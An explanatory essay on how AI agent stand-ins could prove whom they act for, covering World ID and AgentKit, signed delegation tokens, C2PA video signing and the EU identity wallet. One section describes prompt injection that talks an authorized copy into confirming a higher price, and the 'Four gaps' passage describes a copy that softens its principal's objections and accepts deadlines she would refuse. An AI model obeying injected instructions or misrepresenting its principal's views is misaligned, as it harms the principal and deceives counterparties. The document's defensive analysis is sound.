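World ID comes from World, a project formerly called Worldcoin. According to Unchained, its founders are Max Novendstern, Alex Blania and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. To enroll, a person looks into an Orb, a ball-shaped device that photographs their irises. Software turns the pictures into a code and compares it with the codes of earlier enrollees. If it finds no match, the person gets a World ID on their phone and can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove to websites that they have one.

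World reported nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries in March 2026, according to CoinLaw's *World Debuts AgentKit Beta for Human Backed AI Agents*. World had announced 6 million in July 2024. The newer figure is about one person in 450 worldwide, so a bank that required a World ID would turn away almost all its customers. Most people who deal with a stand-in won't have a World ID either.

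World has tried to make its tools easier to get. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes a separate World ID app and open-source software that lets any app use the system. By October the app was available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* explains that it holds three kinds of proof:

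- Proof of Human shows that someone is a unique person, and still requires a visit to an Orb.
- Proof of Presence needs only a quick check by phone.
- Proof of Attributes uses government documents to confirm a detail such as age or nationality.

A website that wants to limit each person to one account should therefore ask for Proof of Human.

Regulators have objected mainly to how Worldcoin collects data. Kenya suspended enrollment in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a halt in March 2024. Adler and colleagues noted that authorities had lifted some restrictions by that August. In January 2025, Brazil's authority barred the project from paying people for iris scans, because someone who needs the money may not consent freely. It is unclear how many restrictions remain.

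On October 19, 2026, World announced a package for banks that combines the World ID app, a tool for Zoom calls and a tool for AI agents, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). The package also includes liveness checks, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

If a tool like this confirms only that a participant in a video call has a World ID, a fraudster who has one can still use a deepfake of the chief executive. If it also compares the face on the screen with one recorded at enrollment, and confirms that a live person is producing the picture, the deepfake should fail, and an employee who knew the chief executive's face could rely on it again. But that check goes beyond a personhood credential, because it ties the credential to a particular face. It would also reject the chief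 executive's authorized AI copy, unless the company had another way to admit it.

### Lending one's personhood to an agent

World's tool for AI agents, AgentKit, came out in March 2026. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes it as letting verified humans delegate their identity to agents. "Identity" is slightly misleading, because the website never learns who the human is. Accounts by AgentLair (2026), a software vendor, and the training company AI CERTs describe the process:

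1. The person scans a code with World's app and signs a delegation to the agent.
2. AgentKit adds the agent's wallet, which contains a secret key, to a public registry called AgentBook and pairs it with an anonymous identifier for the person.
3. When the agent visits a website, the site sends it a challenge, and the agent signs this with its key.
4. The site checks the signature, looks up the anonymous identifier and applies any limits it has set for each person.

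World calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. World first aimed the tool at developers and later opened it to individuals.

AgentKit works well for enforcing per-person limits. If a ticket seller allows four tickets per person, someone who runs 1,000 agents under one World ID still gets only four. World argues that websites may otherwise block agents altogether, noting that Amazon blocked an agent called Muse soon after its launch.

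If an agent uses the same wallet everywhere, privacy is weaker than in Adler and colleagues' design. The operators of two websites could compare wallet addresses and see that they had served the same agent, even without knowing its owner's name.

AgentKit has the same gap for stand-ins as the credential behind it. The chief executive could register her copy, a thief with a World ID could register his deepfake of her, and both agents would be human-backed. The employee would see two valid signatures and two anonymous identifiers, but could not tell from these which agent belonged to her boss or whether either was authorized to approve a payment.

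### Objections and replies

An issuer can turn people away, choose which websites may use its credentials, or secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. One of Ide and Sharma's participants worried about giving a small group of institutions "the power that can be abused later". Adler and colleagues say that people should be able to choose among issuers, that outsiders should audit them, and that a global body with many kinds of members could oversee them. Publishing the software and hardware designs would also help, though they note that Worldcoin's published Orb designs don't fully establish whether each device is trustworthy.

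A choice of issuers protects people only if websites accept several of them. A large social network could accept just one, and its users would have to get their credentials from that issuer.

The issuer's finances also matter. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its WLD cryptocurrency, according to Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026). People who buy the tokens probably want World ID to spread quickly, while users may want it to collect less data or enroll people more carefully. Adler and colleagues warned about such ties in general. They also thanked an employee of Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World ID, for his help, but stated that they did not endorse World ID or any other system.

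Every method of issuing credentials excludes some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document. Iris scans could reach many of them, but one of Ide and Sharma's participants, on the US West Coast, thought travelling to an Orb was impractical. Adler and colleagues respond that these credentials could also reduce exclusion, since some 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions. They suggest that websites require a credential only for extra features and keep the basic service open to everyone.

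That reply is hard to reconcile with another of their arguments. They expect trustworthy people to verify their AI agents voluntarily, which will make unverified agents start to look suspicious. The same could happen to people. If most honest users of a website verify themselves, someone who can't get a credential will look like a bot, even if the website never requires one.

Coercion can come from a government or a partner. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or keep foreign issuers' equipment out of the country. Separate pseudonyms would make it harder to trace a dissident's posts through her credential, but they don't help someone who never gets a credential. An abusive partner could make someone enroll and then take her phone. One of Ide and Sharma's participants suggested a video interview at enrollment, in which the applicant shows the whole room to prove that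 nobody is controlling her. That might catch some cases, but the partner could wait until after the interview to take the phone.

The last objection is that people will sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues reply that a limit of one per person keeps the supply small and the price high, since anyone who sells their only credential loses the use of it. If a credential cost $50, creating 10,000 fake accounts on a website that allows one account per credential would cost $500,000, which would make most spam campaigns unprofitable. That price would not deter a fraud like the Arup call, in which six credentials would have cost $300 and the fraudsters stole US$25.6 million.

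## Signed delegation: how a stand-in could prove whom it speaks for

A human-backed agent can show that some person is responsible for it, but the finance employee also needs to know who that person is and what they have allowed the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and seven colleagues at MIT, Oxford and elsewhere, proposes a way for recipients to check that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the act in question.

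### Borrowing from website logins

South and colleagues build on two standards that many websites already use. One of them, OAuth 2.0, lets a person give one online service limited access to another without sharing a password. Suppose a traveler wants her calendar to show her flights. She logs in to the airline's website and approves this, and the website gives the calendar an access token, a piece of data that the calendar presents each time it fetches her itinerary. The token can let the calendar read her bookings but not cancel them, and it keeps working while she is offline.

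OpenID Connect adds identity verification to OAuth. If the traveler signs in to an online shop with her Google account, Google, as the OpenID provider, checks that she owns the account and gives the shop a signed ID token with information about her.

For AI agents, the design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the principal. It is the same kind of token that the online shop receives.
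- The agent-ID token identifies the copy, and can also describe what the software can and can't do.
- The delegation token ties the other two together. The principal signs it herself. It lists what the copy may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether she has revoked it.

The delegation token contains a hash of each of the other tokens, which ties them together. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so a thief can't attach the principal's permission to his own software.

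The principal sets this up by logging in to her OpenID provider, registering the copy there and signing the delegation token. She could also use W3C's verifiable credentials for some or all of this process. South and colleagues think credentials would protect her privacy better, because an OpenID provider can see which services check her copy. But OpenID Connect has more ready-made software, including tools for renewing and revoking tokens.

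Giving the copy her own password would be simpler, but the other service's records then couldn't distinguish her actions from the copy's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes password sharing as a common way to connect AI agents to other services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that carry two identities, the user's and the agent's. Few organizations are ready for this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% treat AI agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

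### Delivery dates until Friday

In an earlier example, a packaging supplier bought a $50,000 machine because a manufacturer's AI copy had promised to renew its contract. Suppose the manufacturer is more careful next time. Its chief executive lets her copy discuss delivery dates with that supplier until Friday at 5 p.m., but not change prices. South and colleagues don't prescribe an exact layout for the delegation token, but hers could look like this:

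| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | Hash of the chief executive's ID token |
| Stand-in | Hash of the copy's agent-ID token, which includes the copy's public key |
| Recipient | The packaging supplier only |
| Permitted | Discuss delivery dates for current orders |
| Forbidden | Change prices, or do anything else not listed as permitted |
| Valid | Monday 9 a.m. to Friday 5 p.m. |
| Revocation | A serial number, and a web address where the supplier can check it |
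| Log | A web address where the supplier can record what the copy asked for |
| Signature | Made with the chief executive's secret key |

When the copy calls, the supplier's software would do the following:

1. Get the chief executive's public key from the manufacturer's OpenID provider, using an address already in the supplier's records, and check her signature on the delegation token.
2. Check the signatures on the user's ID token and the agent-ID token, and make sure their hashes match those in the delegation token.
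3. Send the caller a new random number and check that it can sign this with the copy's secret key.
4. Confirm that the delegation token names this supplier and has not expired.
5. Ask the revocation address whether the chief executive has withdrawn her permission.
6. Compare each request with the permitted and forbidden acts, and record the result.

The software could finish the first five checks before anyone at the supplier sees the copy's face. They would show that the chief executive's key signed the permission, but not that the company lets her delegate this task to software. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's powers against the same company record that lists what human employees may do. The result also depends on how carefully the OpenID provider confirmed the chief executive's identity, and state-issued identity could help with that.

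If the copy calls again on Saturday morning, the fourth check fails and the supplier doesn't act on the call. But expiry doesn't undo anything that happened earlier, such as the supplier hiring a truck because of a conversation on Thursday.

Revoking permission may not stop a stand-in immediately. On Wednesday, the chief executive learns that her copy has been using an old delivery schedule and withdraws its permission. The copy will fail the supplier's next revocation check, but if the supplier's software checks only when a call begins, a call already in progress will continue. She should also phone the supplier, because the copy could still have apparent authority.

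She may not be the only person who authorized the copy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA in which an agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. If the head of logistics had separately authorized the copy, it would keep its access under his permission after hers ended.

Now suppose the copy offers to pay 3% more for faster delivery. The signatures are valid and the caller is the authorized copy, but the request fails the sixth check, so the supplier's software should refuse to record the new price. If the supplier accepts the offer anyway, it will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the copy could change prices, because it had received the chief executive's signed statement that the copy could not.

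Finally, a thief calls with a perfect deepfake of the chief executive and asks the supplier to send its next load to a different warehouse. He has no valid token, so he fails the first check no matter how good the deepfake is. If he has intercepted the real copy's tokens, he can show them but can't answer the challenge in the third check. If he edits the scope to include delivery addresses, her signature no longer matches.

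The impersonator's best option is to claim to be the chief executive herself, live on the call, because she doesn't need a delegation token to speak for herself. The supplier therefore needs a rule for callers without a token. It could ask the caller to log in through the manufacturer's OpenID provider, or call the chief executive back on a number it already has.

### Signed records for recorded video

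A recorded video can't answer a challenge, but its maker can sign it. Under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the software that makes or edits a video attaches a record of the video's origin and changes, with a hash of the video. The maker's signature covers both the record and the hash. A viewer's software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the video since.

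Klarna could have digitally signed its avatar's results video so that a journalist who received it from a stranger could check that it came from Klarna. An impersonator could sign a fake video too, but would need Klarna's key to sign it as Klarna.

A signature identifies whoever signed the video, who may not be the person in it. If Brazil's Liberal Party had signed the Bolsonaro avatar's speech, the signature would have shown that the video came from the party, which nobody disputed, but not that Bolsonaro approved the words. He would have had to sign the video himself, which he had good reason not to do, to show that he approved them.

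The record is also easy to lose. Social media platforms and messaging apps often discard attached data when they compress a video, and a screen recording is a new file with no record. If someone trims the video with software that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. South and colleagues describe a similar problem with signing an AI system's output, where a harmless edit breaks the signature just as a malicious one does. An invisible watermark can help software find a lost record, but only if the maker added the watermark.

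Even when the record survives, viewers often ignore it. Some apps don't display it, and others put it behind a small icon. Since most genuine videos have no such record, its absence isn't suspicious. A company could change this for its own videos by signing all of them and telling investors to distrust any that lack its signature.

### Standards and pilots in 2026

No single standard for identifying AI agents was final by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. Most of the necessary parts exist, but no specification explains how to combine OAuth's extensions into one system for delegating to agents, as Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, a July draft for an internet standard.

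Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, regulations and guides in April and rated only one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, as ready for use. It identifies a running program but doesn't cover what the program may do. They found that OAuth works well when one person delegates to one agent, as in the supplier example.

But the example also involves two companies. *AIP* (2026), which proposes another protocol for agents, explains that one organization can't verify another's OAuth tokens unless they have linked their systems in advance. A politician can't arrange this with every voter the way a manufacturer can with a regular supplier.

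Proving whom a stand-in speaks for gets harder if it delegates part of its task, for example by asking a freight company's agent to find a truck. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require recipients to check the whole chain of permissions and would bar agents from passing on more power than they have. Some token formats let an agent create a token with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but South's white paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" in such systems because there is no clear way to cancel permissions that agents have already passed on.

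NIST is working on guidance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for AI agents. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November 10 conference talk, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 responses to the paper and still calls the project "planned". NIST followed up with the August post on common mistakes and another in October on design principles.

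Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project would cover agents within a company, not external agents from untrusted sources. The project might therefore help the finance employee check an AI stand-in for her own chief executive, but it would do less for a supplier who gets a call from a stand-in for another company's chief executive.

NIST's work on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed recommendations for issuing, verifying and revoking them in government cloud systems, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

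The OpenID Foundation has mostly tried to define the problem. In comments to NIST in March 2026, an OpenID Foundation (2026) group described a gap between the detailed control people expect over agents and what companies have built. Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents, and Nvidia has combined controls on agents' identity, authority and access in its Open Agent Safety Platform, according to Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026). The foundation's October 2025 white paper warned that such systems might not work with one another.

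Online shopping has the closest thing to signed delegation in practical use. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. A customer might sign an intent mandate telling an agent to buy running shoes for under $100. When the agent finds a pair, she approves the purchase by signing a cart mandate. If she has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate for her, but only if the shoes meet her conditions exactly. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to shops.

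These systems have an advantage over the supplier example because a purchase has an exact price and product. *Provable Authority* adds a check of the agent's authority just before each transaction, followed by a single-use credential. The manufacturer could do something similar by having its chief executive approve a specific delivery date, but she would have to be available each time.

None of these projects appears to have tested signed delegation with a stand-in that uses a real person's face or voice.

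### Stolen keys

The damage from a stolen key depends on whose key it is. The copy's key is stored on the server that runs the copy, and an outside company may own that server. Someone who steals the key can pass as the copy, but only to discuss delivery dates with one supplier until Friday. The thief could still disrupt a week's deliveries, but couldn't obtain a large payment unless the supplier ignored those limits.

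Anyone who steals the chief executive's signing key can create a token with any permissions they like. She should therefore keep the key on a separate device from her AI stand-in, and the company could require a second person's signature on any token that involves money.

Many tokens in use today are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief doesn't need to steal a key as well. NIST warns that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession fixes much of this problem by tying a token to a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless without the key.

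Short expiry times also limit the damage, but software can do a lot in a few minutes. South's white paper suggests also limiting the number of uses. If the chief executive's token allowed five requests, a thief could make no more than five, even if the executive didn't notice the theft until Friday.

### Scopes that leave room for argument

The word "discuss" in the example token leaves unclear whether the copy may agree to a new date or only talk about one. If the copy says "Thursday works for us" and the supplier reschedules its production, the two companies could easily disagree about whether the manufacturer is bound. A valid signature wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it proves only that the chief executive signed the token and doesn't clarify what "discuss" permits.

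South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting its resources, meaning the data and tools it can use. They recommend limiting resources first and treating instructions about tasks as extra guidance, because tasks are hard to define precisely, whereas a computer can reliably block access to a file.

The manufacturer could let the copy read the delivery schedule and use an online form that changes only dates, but give it no access to prices. The two companies could then agree that a change counts only if it goes through the form, so the copy saying "Thursday works for us" would not by itself change the delivery date.

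The chief executive probably won't want to write computer rules herself. South and colleagues suggest that she describe the limits in ordinary English, have a language model translate them into rules, and review the result before signing. The model may mistranslate her instructions, and she may not notice, especially if the rules are long. South and colleagues leave the reliability of such translations to future research.

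Limits on single requests can also fail to limit their combined effect. If each request may delay a delivery by only one day, ten requests can delay it by ten. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that records actions so it can reject forbidden combinations.

The token has to specify, in terms that both companies' computers can check, which acts the stand-in is allowed to perform. Which acts should be allowed at all is a separate question.

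### A copy that someone talks into a higher price

A salesperson at the supplier might tell the copy that the chief executive has already approved a 3% price increase and ask it to confirm. Someone could also hide instructions in a document that the copy reads, which is called prompt injection. If either trick works, every signature is still valid, because the caller is the software that the chief executive authorized. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

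Limiting the copy's resources also helps here, because a copy without access to the pricing system can't enter a new price even if someone fools it. But a copy that has been told the manufacturer will run out of boxes on Thursday could still reveal this to the supplier, who could then demand more money. The safest protection is to withhold that information from the copy, though this may make it less useful for discussing delivery dates.

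The sixth check also depends on the supplier to run it properly. South and colleagues warn that a third party can become a "critical point of failure" if the principal relies on it to enforce limits. Here, the supplier has a reason to ignore the limit because it would profit from a higher price. The manufacturer should run the same check itself before paying an invoice.

The chief executive could insist on approving every request herself, but both NIST and South's white paper warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. It would be better to ask her only about unusual ones, though someone would then have to decide correctly what counts as unusual. For example, the copy could request an ordinary change of date by itself, while any mention of price would send a message to her phone.

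### Recipients who never check

Signed delegation has a clear advantage over labels, because a fraudster can copy a label but can't produce the chief executive's signature. In one version of the earlier example, half the fraudsters escaped detection by adding false labels. If the company's software checked signatures instead, their messages would fail the check.

Signed delegation works only if someone checks the token. An employee who gets an ordinary phone call sees no token, and a thief can say that the system is down or that the matter is too urgent to wait for one. The Arup employee set aside his doubts about the first email, and he might have ignored a missing token too, especially if genuine calls often lacked one.

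Contracts could give businesses a reason to check tokens. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted. Under this law, if two businesses agree on a security procedure and one of them doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. The manufacturer could write token checks into its supply contract. But the rule concerns changes and errors in electronic records, so it might not cover a thief's spoken request.

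The supplier's order system could refuse any change of address without a valid signature from someone with the power to approve it, whether an authorized copy or a human manager. This would be more reliable than leaving the decision to the person on the call, because even an employee completely convinced by the deepfake could not send the boxes to the thief.

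## The EU digital identity wallet: official proof of identity and authority

The packaging supplier's checks depend on someone confirming that the signing key belongs to the chief executive. In the European Union, a state-backed phone app could soon provide that confirmation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to offer at least one European Digital Identity Wallet. The regulation amends eIDAS, a 2014 law on electronic identification and signatures.

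A wallet holds official data about its owner, such as her name and date of birth, and digital versions of documents such as a driving licence or a degree. Using one is voluntary, and free for individuals.

### What the wallet does and who must accept it

The wallet must allow selective disclosure, which lets its owner show some of her data and keep the rest private. A wine shop could learn that a customer is over 18 without learning her name or birthday. Businesses that rely on wallets must register, declare what data they will request, and ask for nothing else.

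The owner can also use the wallet to make a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one in every member state. For this kind of digital signature, she needs a certificate for her key from a qualified trust service provider, a supervised company or public body that checks her identity. A certified device creates the signature, and she must be able to use the key under her "sole control". Individuals can sign for free, but a state may limit this to non-professional use, so a director who signs for her company might have to pay.

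Three groups have to accept the wallet:

- Public bodies must accept it for any online service that requires electronic identification.
- Private businesses must accept it by late December 2027 if a law or contract obliges them to use strong authentication, meaning at least two independent checks, such as a PIN and a phone. Many banks, energy suppliers and telecom companies are in this group. Small businesses are exempt.
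- Very large online platforms must accept it if they require users to authenticate themselves.

Private businesses and platforms have to accept the wallet only when the user asks. An ordinary landlord would usually have no duty to accept it at all.

EU states must offer a wallet by December 24, 2026, and most will miss the deadline. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026), and it is unclear which three. In early December, Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

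Those two accounts may differ because a country can release an app before it is certified. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements in December, and *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026) cites a draft certification scheme. The Commission must eventually publish a list of certified wallets, which will show more reliably who has complied.

### What a wallet could prove on a call

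Suppose the finance employee's company asks anyone who requests a payment on a call to confirm their name and position with a wallet. The real chief executive approves the request on her phone, and the employee sees her name and an official statement that she runs the company. A thief with a wallet can show only his own name. The wallet is a big improvement on a personhood credential, which does not reveal its holder's name.

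The chief executive's AI copy has no wallet, so it would need a delegation token instead. But the employee would at least know she was not talking to the chief executive in person.

A thief could still call the real chief executive at the same moment and trick her into approving the request. Her wallet would show who was asking for her data, but that helps only if she reads it.

Owners can also use their wallets to approve payments. The wallet displays the amount and the payee, and signs both if the owner agrees. This protects against someone who breaks into a bank account, but it would not have prevented Arup's loss. The employee was entitled to make the transfers and meant to, so he would have approved each one.

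### Can software be a representative?

EU law provides for people to act on behalf of others. Member states must let trust service providers check "powers and mandates to represent natural or legal persons" against official registers, where these exist. A provider can then issue a credential, called an attestation, stating, for example, that someone is a director of a particular company. Unlike a paper power of attorney, the attestation includes details of where the recipient can check whether it is still valid.

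An attestation can be wrong, for example if it names a director who has resigned. Under the original 2014 text on EUR-Lex, if someone loses money because a qualified provider broke its duties, the law presumes that the provider was at fault unless it proves otherwise. However, a provider is not liable for uses beyond limits that it properly announced in advance.

The EU regulation defines a wallet's user as a person, a legal entity such as a company, or a human who represents one of these, so software can't be the representative. The European Commission's *European Digital Identity Wallet* (2025), the technical framework for wallets, describes representatives such as a parent acting for a child, a carer acting for an elderly relative and someone who holds a power of attorney. It also assumes that only the user can access or control the wallet. A newer version has come out, but a technical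 document can't change the regulation's definition.

Blycha and colleagues confirm that the EU has no identity wallet for autonomous agents. They suggest that an identified person could instead obtain an attestation stating what an agent may do. The regulation seems to allow this, because an attestation can describe an object as well as a person. For instance, a wallet can already hold a car's registration. An AI copy could have a similar document naming its owner, but the document would not make the copy a legal representative.

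*Mandato* (2026) proposes a scheme similar to the delegation tokens in the previous section, but backed by EU trust services. The principal signs a mandate for an AI agent, separate software blocks any action outside the mandate, and a log links each entry to the one before it so that nobody can alter earlier entries undetected. This would give a recipient better evidence of who authorized the agent, but it would not turn the agent's acts into the principal's own signature.

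A planned wallet for companies, the European Business Wallet, might go further. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains a June draft that would let a company assign different roles in its wallet to employees and other authorized people or firms. The draft mentions AI agents as a use that later technical rules could add. However, these roles would be purely technical and would neither create nor limit a power of attorney, so giving a copy access to a company's wallet would not by itself entitle the copy to sign contracts.

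### A director who wants her copy to sign a lease

Suppose the director of a small design company has an AI copy that looks for office space. It negotiates a three-year lease on an office at €4,000 a month, or €144,000 in total. The landlord wants a qualified electronic signature today. The director is busy and tells the copy to sign.

The copy can't sign as itself, because under eIDAS only a human can create an electronic signature. It would have to use the director's key, which must be under her sole control.

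The 2014 text allows her to leave a signing device with someone else, or to sign through a provider's server, as long as she keeps sole control over the use of the key. The 2024 amendment adds that only a qualified trust service provider may manage the key for her. The technology company that runs her copy probably isn't one, in which case it isn't allowed to store her key next to the copy.

She might leave the key with a proper provider, give the copy her PIN, and argue that the copy is only a tool, like an autopen. That is reasonable if she has read the final lease and the copy just presses the button. The argument is much weaker if the copy chooses the terms or decides when to sign, because she then doesn't know what her key is signing. Anyone who could talk the copy into signing would also have some control over her key. No EU court appears to have ruled on this, but I expect a copy free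 to decide what to sign would fail the test.

The landlord probably couldn't tell whether the director or her copy entered the PIN, because his software checks the certificate and the mathematics, which are the same in both cases. So a signature can pass every technical check and still fail the legal condition of sole control.

The signature might still have legal effect, because under EU law a court cannot reject a signature just because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified standard. National law decides what that effect is. If the director later regretted the lease and argued that her copy had signed it, a court would probably have little sympathy, because she chose to hand over the PIN.

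The safer division of work looks like this:

| Step | Can the copy do it? | What the director does herself |
|---|---|---|
| Find an office and negotiate | Yes | Sets the limits |
| Prove who she is | No | Gets a wallet and approves what it shows the landlord |
| Prove that she represents the company | No | Obtains the attestation and presents it |
| Draft the lease | Yes | Reads the final version |
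| Sign | No | Approves the signature on her own device |
| Pay the deposit by wallet | No | Checks the amount and payee, then approves |

She doesn't need to visit the landlord for any of this. Once she has the wallet and the attestation, she could read and sign the lease on her phone at an airport. If even that is too much trouble, she can give a human colleague a power of attorney, and he can sign with his own key.

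The company could also use an electronic seal, an organization's equivalent of a signature. A seal shows that a document came from the company and that nobody has changed it since. The company must control the key, but the law doesn't require one person to have sole control, so software could plausibly apply seals automatically. The 2014 text mentions sealing a company's software code. The design company could seal every message from the copy, and the landlord would know that they came from the genuine copy and not a thief's.

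A company's seal on a lease is evidence of where the lease came from, but it doesn't show that anyone with the power to rent an office agreed to it. Whether the lease binds the company depends on national law.

National law also decides what form a lease must take, because eIDAS does not govern the validity of contracts. One country might require a notary for a kind of lease that another might let the parties agree by email. Where emails are enough, the copy could cause trouble just by writing "we accept", without using the director's key. The strict rules on qualified signatures would not help her, because nobody would have used one. She should therefore tell the landlord at the start of negotiations that only a lease with her qualified signature will bind the company.

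### India's one-time keys

India, by contrast, uses a new signing key for each signature. Its national identity system, Aadhaar, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints and irises. To sign a document with Aadhaar eSign, the holder confirms her identity with a fingerprint or iris scan, or with a one-time code sent to her phone. A licensed provider then creates the key and destroys it after use.

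Because the key no longer exists, neither a thief nor an AI copy of the director can use it later. But a copy that can read her text messages could enter the one-time code for her, though it could not supply her fingerprint. The Aadhaar check also proves only who she is, so the landlord would need separate proof that she may sign for the company. An EU wallet is supposed to be able to carry that proof.

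### Privacy and exclusion

The regulation forbids governments and companies from using the wallet to track people online, as critics fear they will. A university that issues a digital degree is not allowed to learn which employers see it, and the wallet's provider may collect only the usage data the service needs. Websites must also accept a pseudonym when no law requires them to know who the user is.

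The technology is less certain to meet these rules. Two websites might recognize the same person by comparing unique codes in her attestations. Zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this, and the regulation encourages states to include them, but as of February 2026 the wallet's designers had not decided how to do so. In the meantime, issuers can reduce the risk by giving each person many single-use attestations.

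Another objection is that businesses will ask for too much information. The landlord needs the director's name and proof of her position, but he might also request her home address and date of birth. Her wallet is supposed to warn her if he asks for more than he registered for. According to an open letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works (2026), this warning relies on registration certificates, which give the wallet a record of what each business has declared. The letter argues that these certificates must be mandatory, and that the Commission's latest draft rules risk weakening protections in the regulation. The criticism seems right, because a ban on excessive requests is of limited use if the director can't tell when a request is excessive.

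Owners also depend on whoever runs the wallet. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) argues that this undermines the "full control" that the regulation promises them, especially if a provider abuses its position. The regulation addresses this mainly by requiring certification and open-source code for the app, although states may keep some of their server code secret. If a security breach makes a country's wallets unreliable, the state must suspend them, and must withdraw them if the problem isn't fixed within three months. Suspending the wallets protects the landlord from false identities, but it could also leave the director unable to sign the lease on the day it is due.

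The regulation requires that other ways of proving identity remain available to people who can't or don't want to use a wallet. Services must not put these people at a disadvantage, and wallets must be accessible to people with disabilities. These are good rules, but a breach may be hard to prove. For example, if wallet users get an answer in a minute and everyone else waits three weeks for an appointment, an office can attribute the delay to a staff shortage.

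The assumption that nobody shares a phone also causes a problem for people who rely on a relative to go online. For example, an elderly man's daughter shouldn't use his wallet for him. She is meant to have her own wallet, with an attestation that she may act for him, but someone first has to help him grant her that power.

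## Which acts a stand-in may perform: limits compared across the cases

A daughter with the right attestation can act for her elderly father because the law recognizes her as his representative. The law doesn't recognize an AI copy in this way, so the people who deploy copies have mostly set their own limits on what the copies may do.

| Copy | Disclosed? | Repeats or improvises? | Can it commit the principal? | Who answers for errors? | How can a recipient check? |
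|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna's and Zoom's avatars | At the start | Repeats a script | No power to sign | The company and whoever approved the script | Read the published results |
| Customers Bancorp's clone | After nearly half an hour | Repeats prepared remarks | No power to sign | The bank and whoever approved the remarks | Ask the real Sam Sidhu on the same call |
| Circle's Jeremy Allaire | Yes | Improvises | No known power | Circle, and Allaire in practice | Ask Allaire |
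| Meta's planned Mark Zuckerberg | Staff would presumably know | Would improvise | No known power | Unclear | Ask a manager |
| Duan Tao's copy | Presented as an AI avatar | Improvises | Can't prescribe | Unclear: Duan or Ant | See another doctor |
| Zhang Tao's copy | Presented as an AI agent | Improvises, then hands over | Zhang makes the diagnosis | Zhang after the handover; unclear before | Switch to Zhang |
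| Bolsonaro avatar | In its opening words | Repeats a script | No, but it endorsed a candidate | Disputed | Voters had no way to ask him |
| AI Mark | Yes, though it called itself an MP | Improvises | No formal power | Mark Sewards, politically | Contact his office |
| US texting bots | Depends on the state and campaign | Improvise | No known power | Probably the campaign | Contact the campaign |

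As far as public accounts show, no copy in the table can sign, pay or prescribe, and none gives recipients a signed permission to check. The copies differ most in whether a recipient with doubts can reach the real person. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the clone at Customers Bancorp only read prepared remarks, and the real Sidhu then took questions. An analyst could therefore ask him about any sentence within the hour. Duan's patients have no clear way to reach the real Duan.

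A copy can also cause trouble without any power to sign, as AI Mark did with its answer about the Iraq war.

### Four gaps

*Cognitive Digital Twins* argues that acting through a copy leaves four gaps. Its example is Maya, an imaginary designer and team lead whose copy answers messages and attends minor meetings for her. Colleagues start to treat the copy as Maya. The copy accepts deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

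A client who gets the message "Friday works for us" may not know whether it came from Maya, from her copy, or from Maya with the copy's help. This uncertainty is the source gap, and an honest label removes most of it.

The authorization gap can remain even if the client knows that Maya's copy wrote the message. Maya lets the copy arrange deadlines, so it was allowed to agree to a Friday deadline, but she would have refused because her best designer is away that week. A signed delegation token would correctly show that the copy had permission, but Maya would still have a deadline she can't meet.

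The interpretation gap appears when people mistake the copy's tone or decisions for Maya's own. If she thinks a design is unusable and her copy calls it "a promising start", the client will probably conclude she likes it. Neither a label nor a token corrects this, because the client can't tell what Maya would have written.

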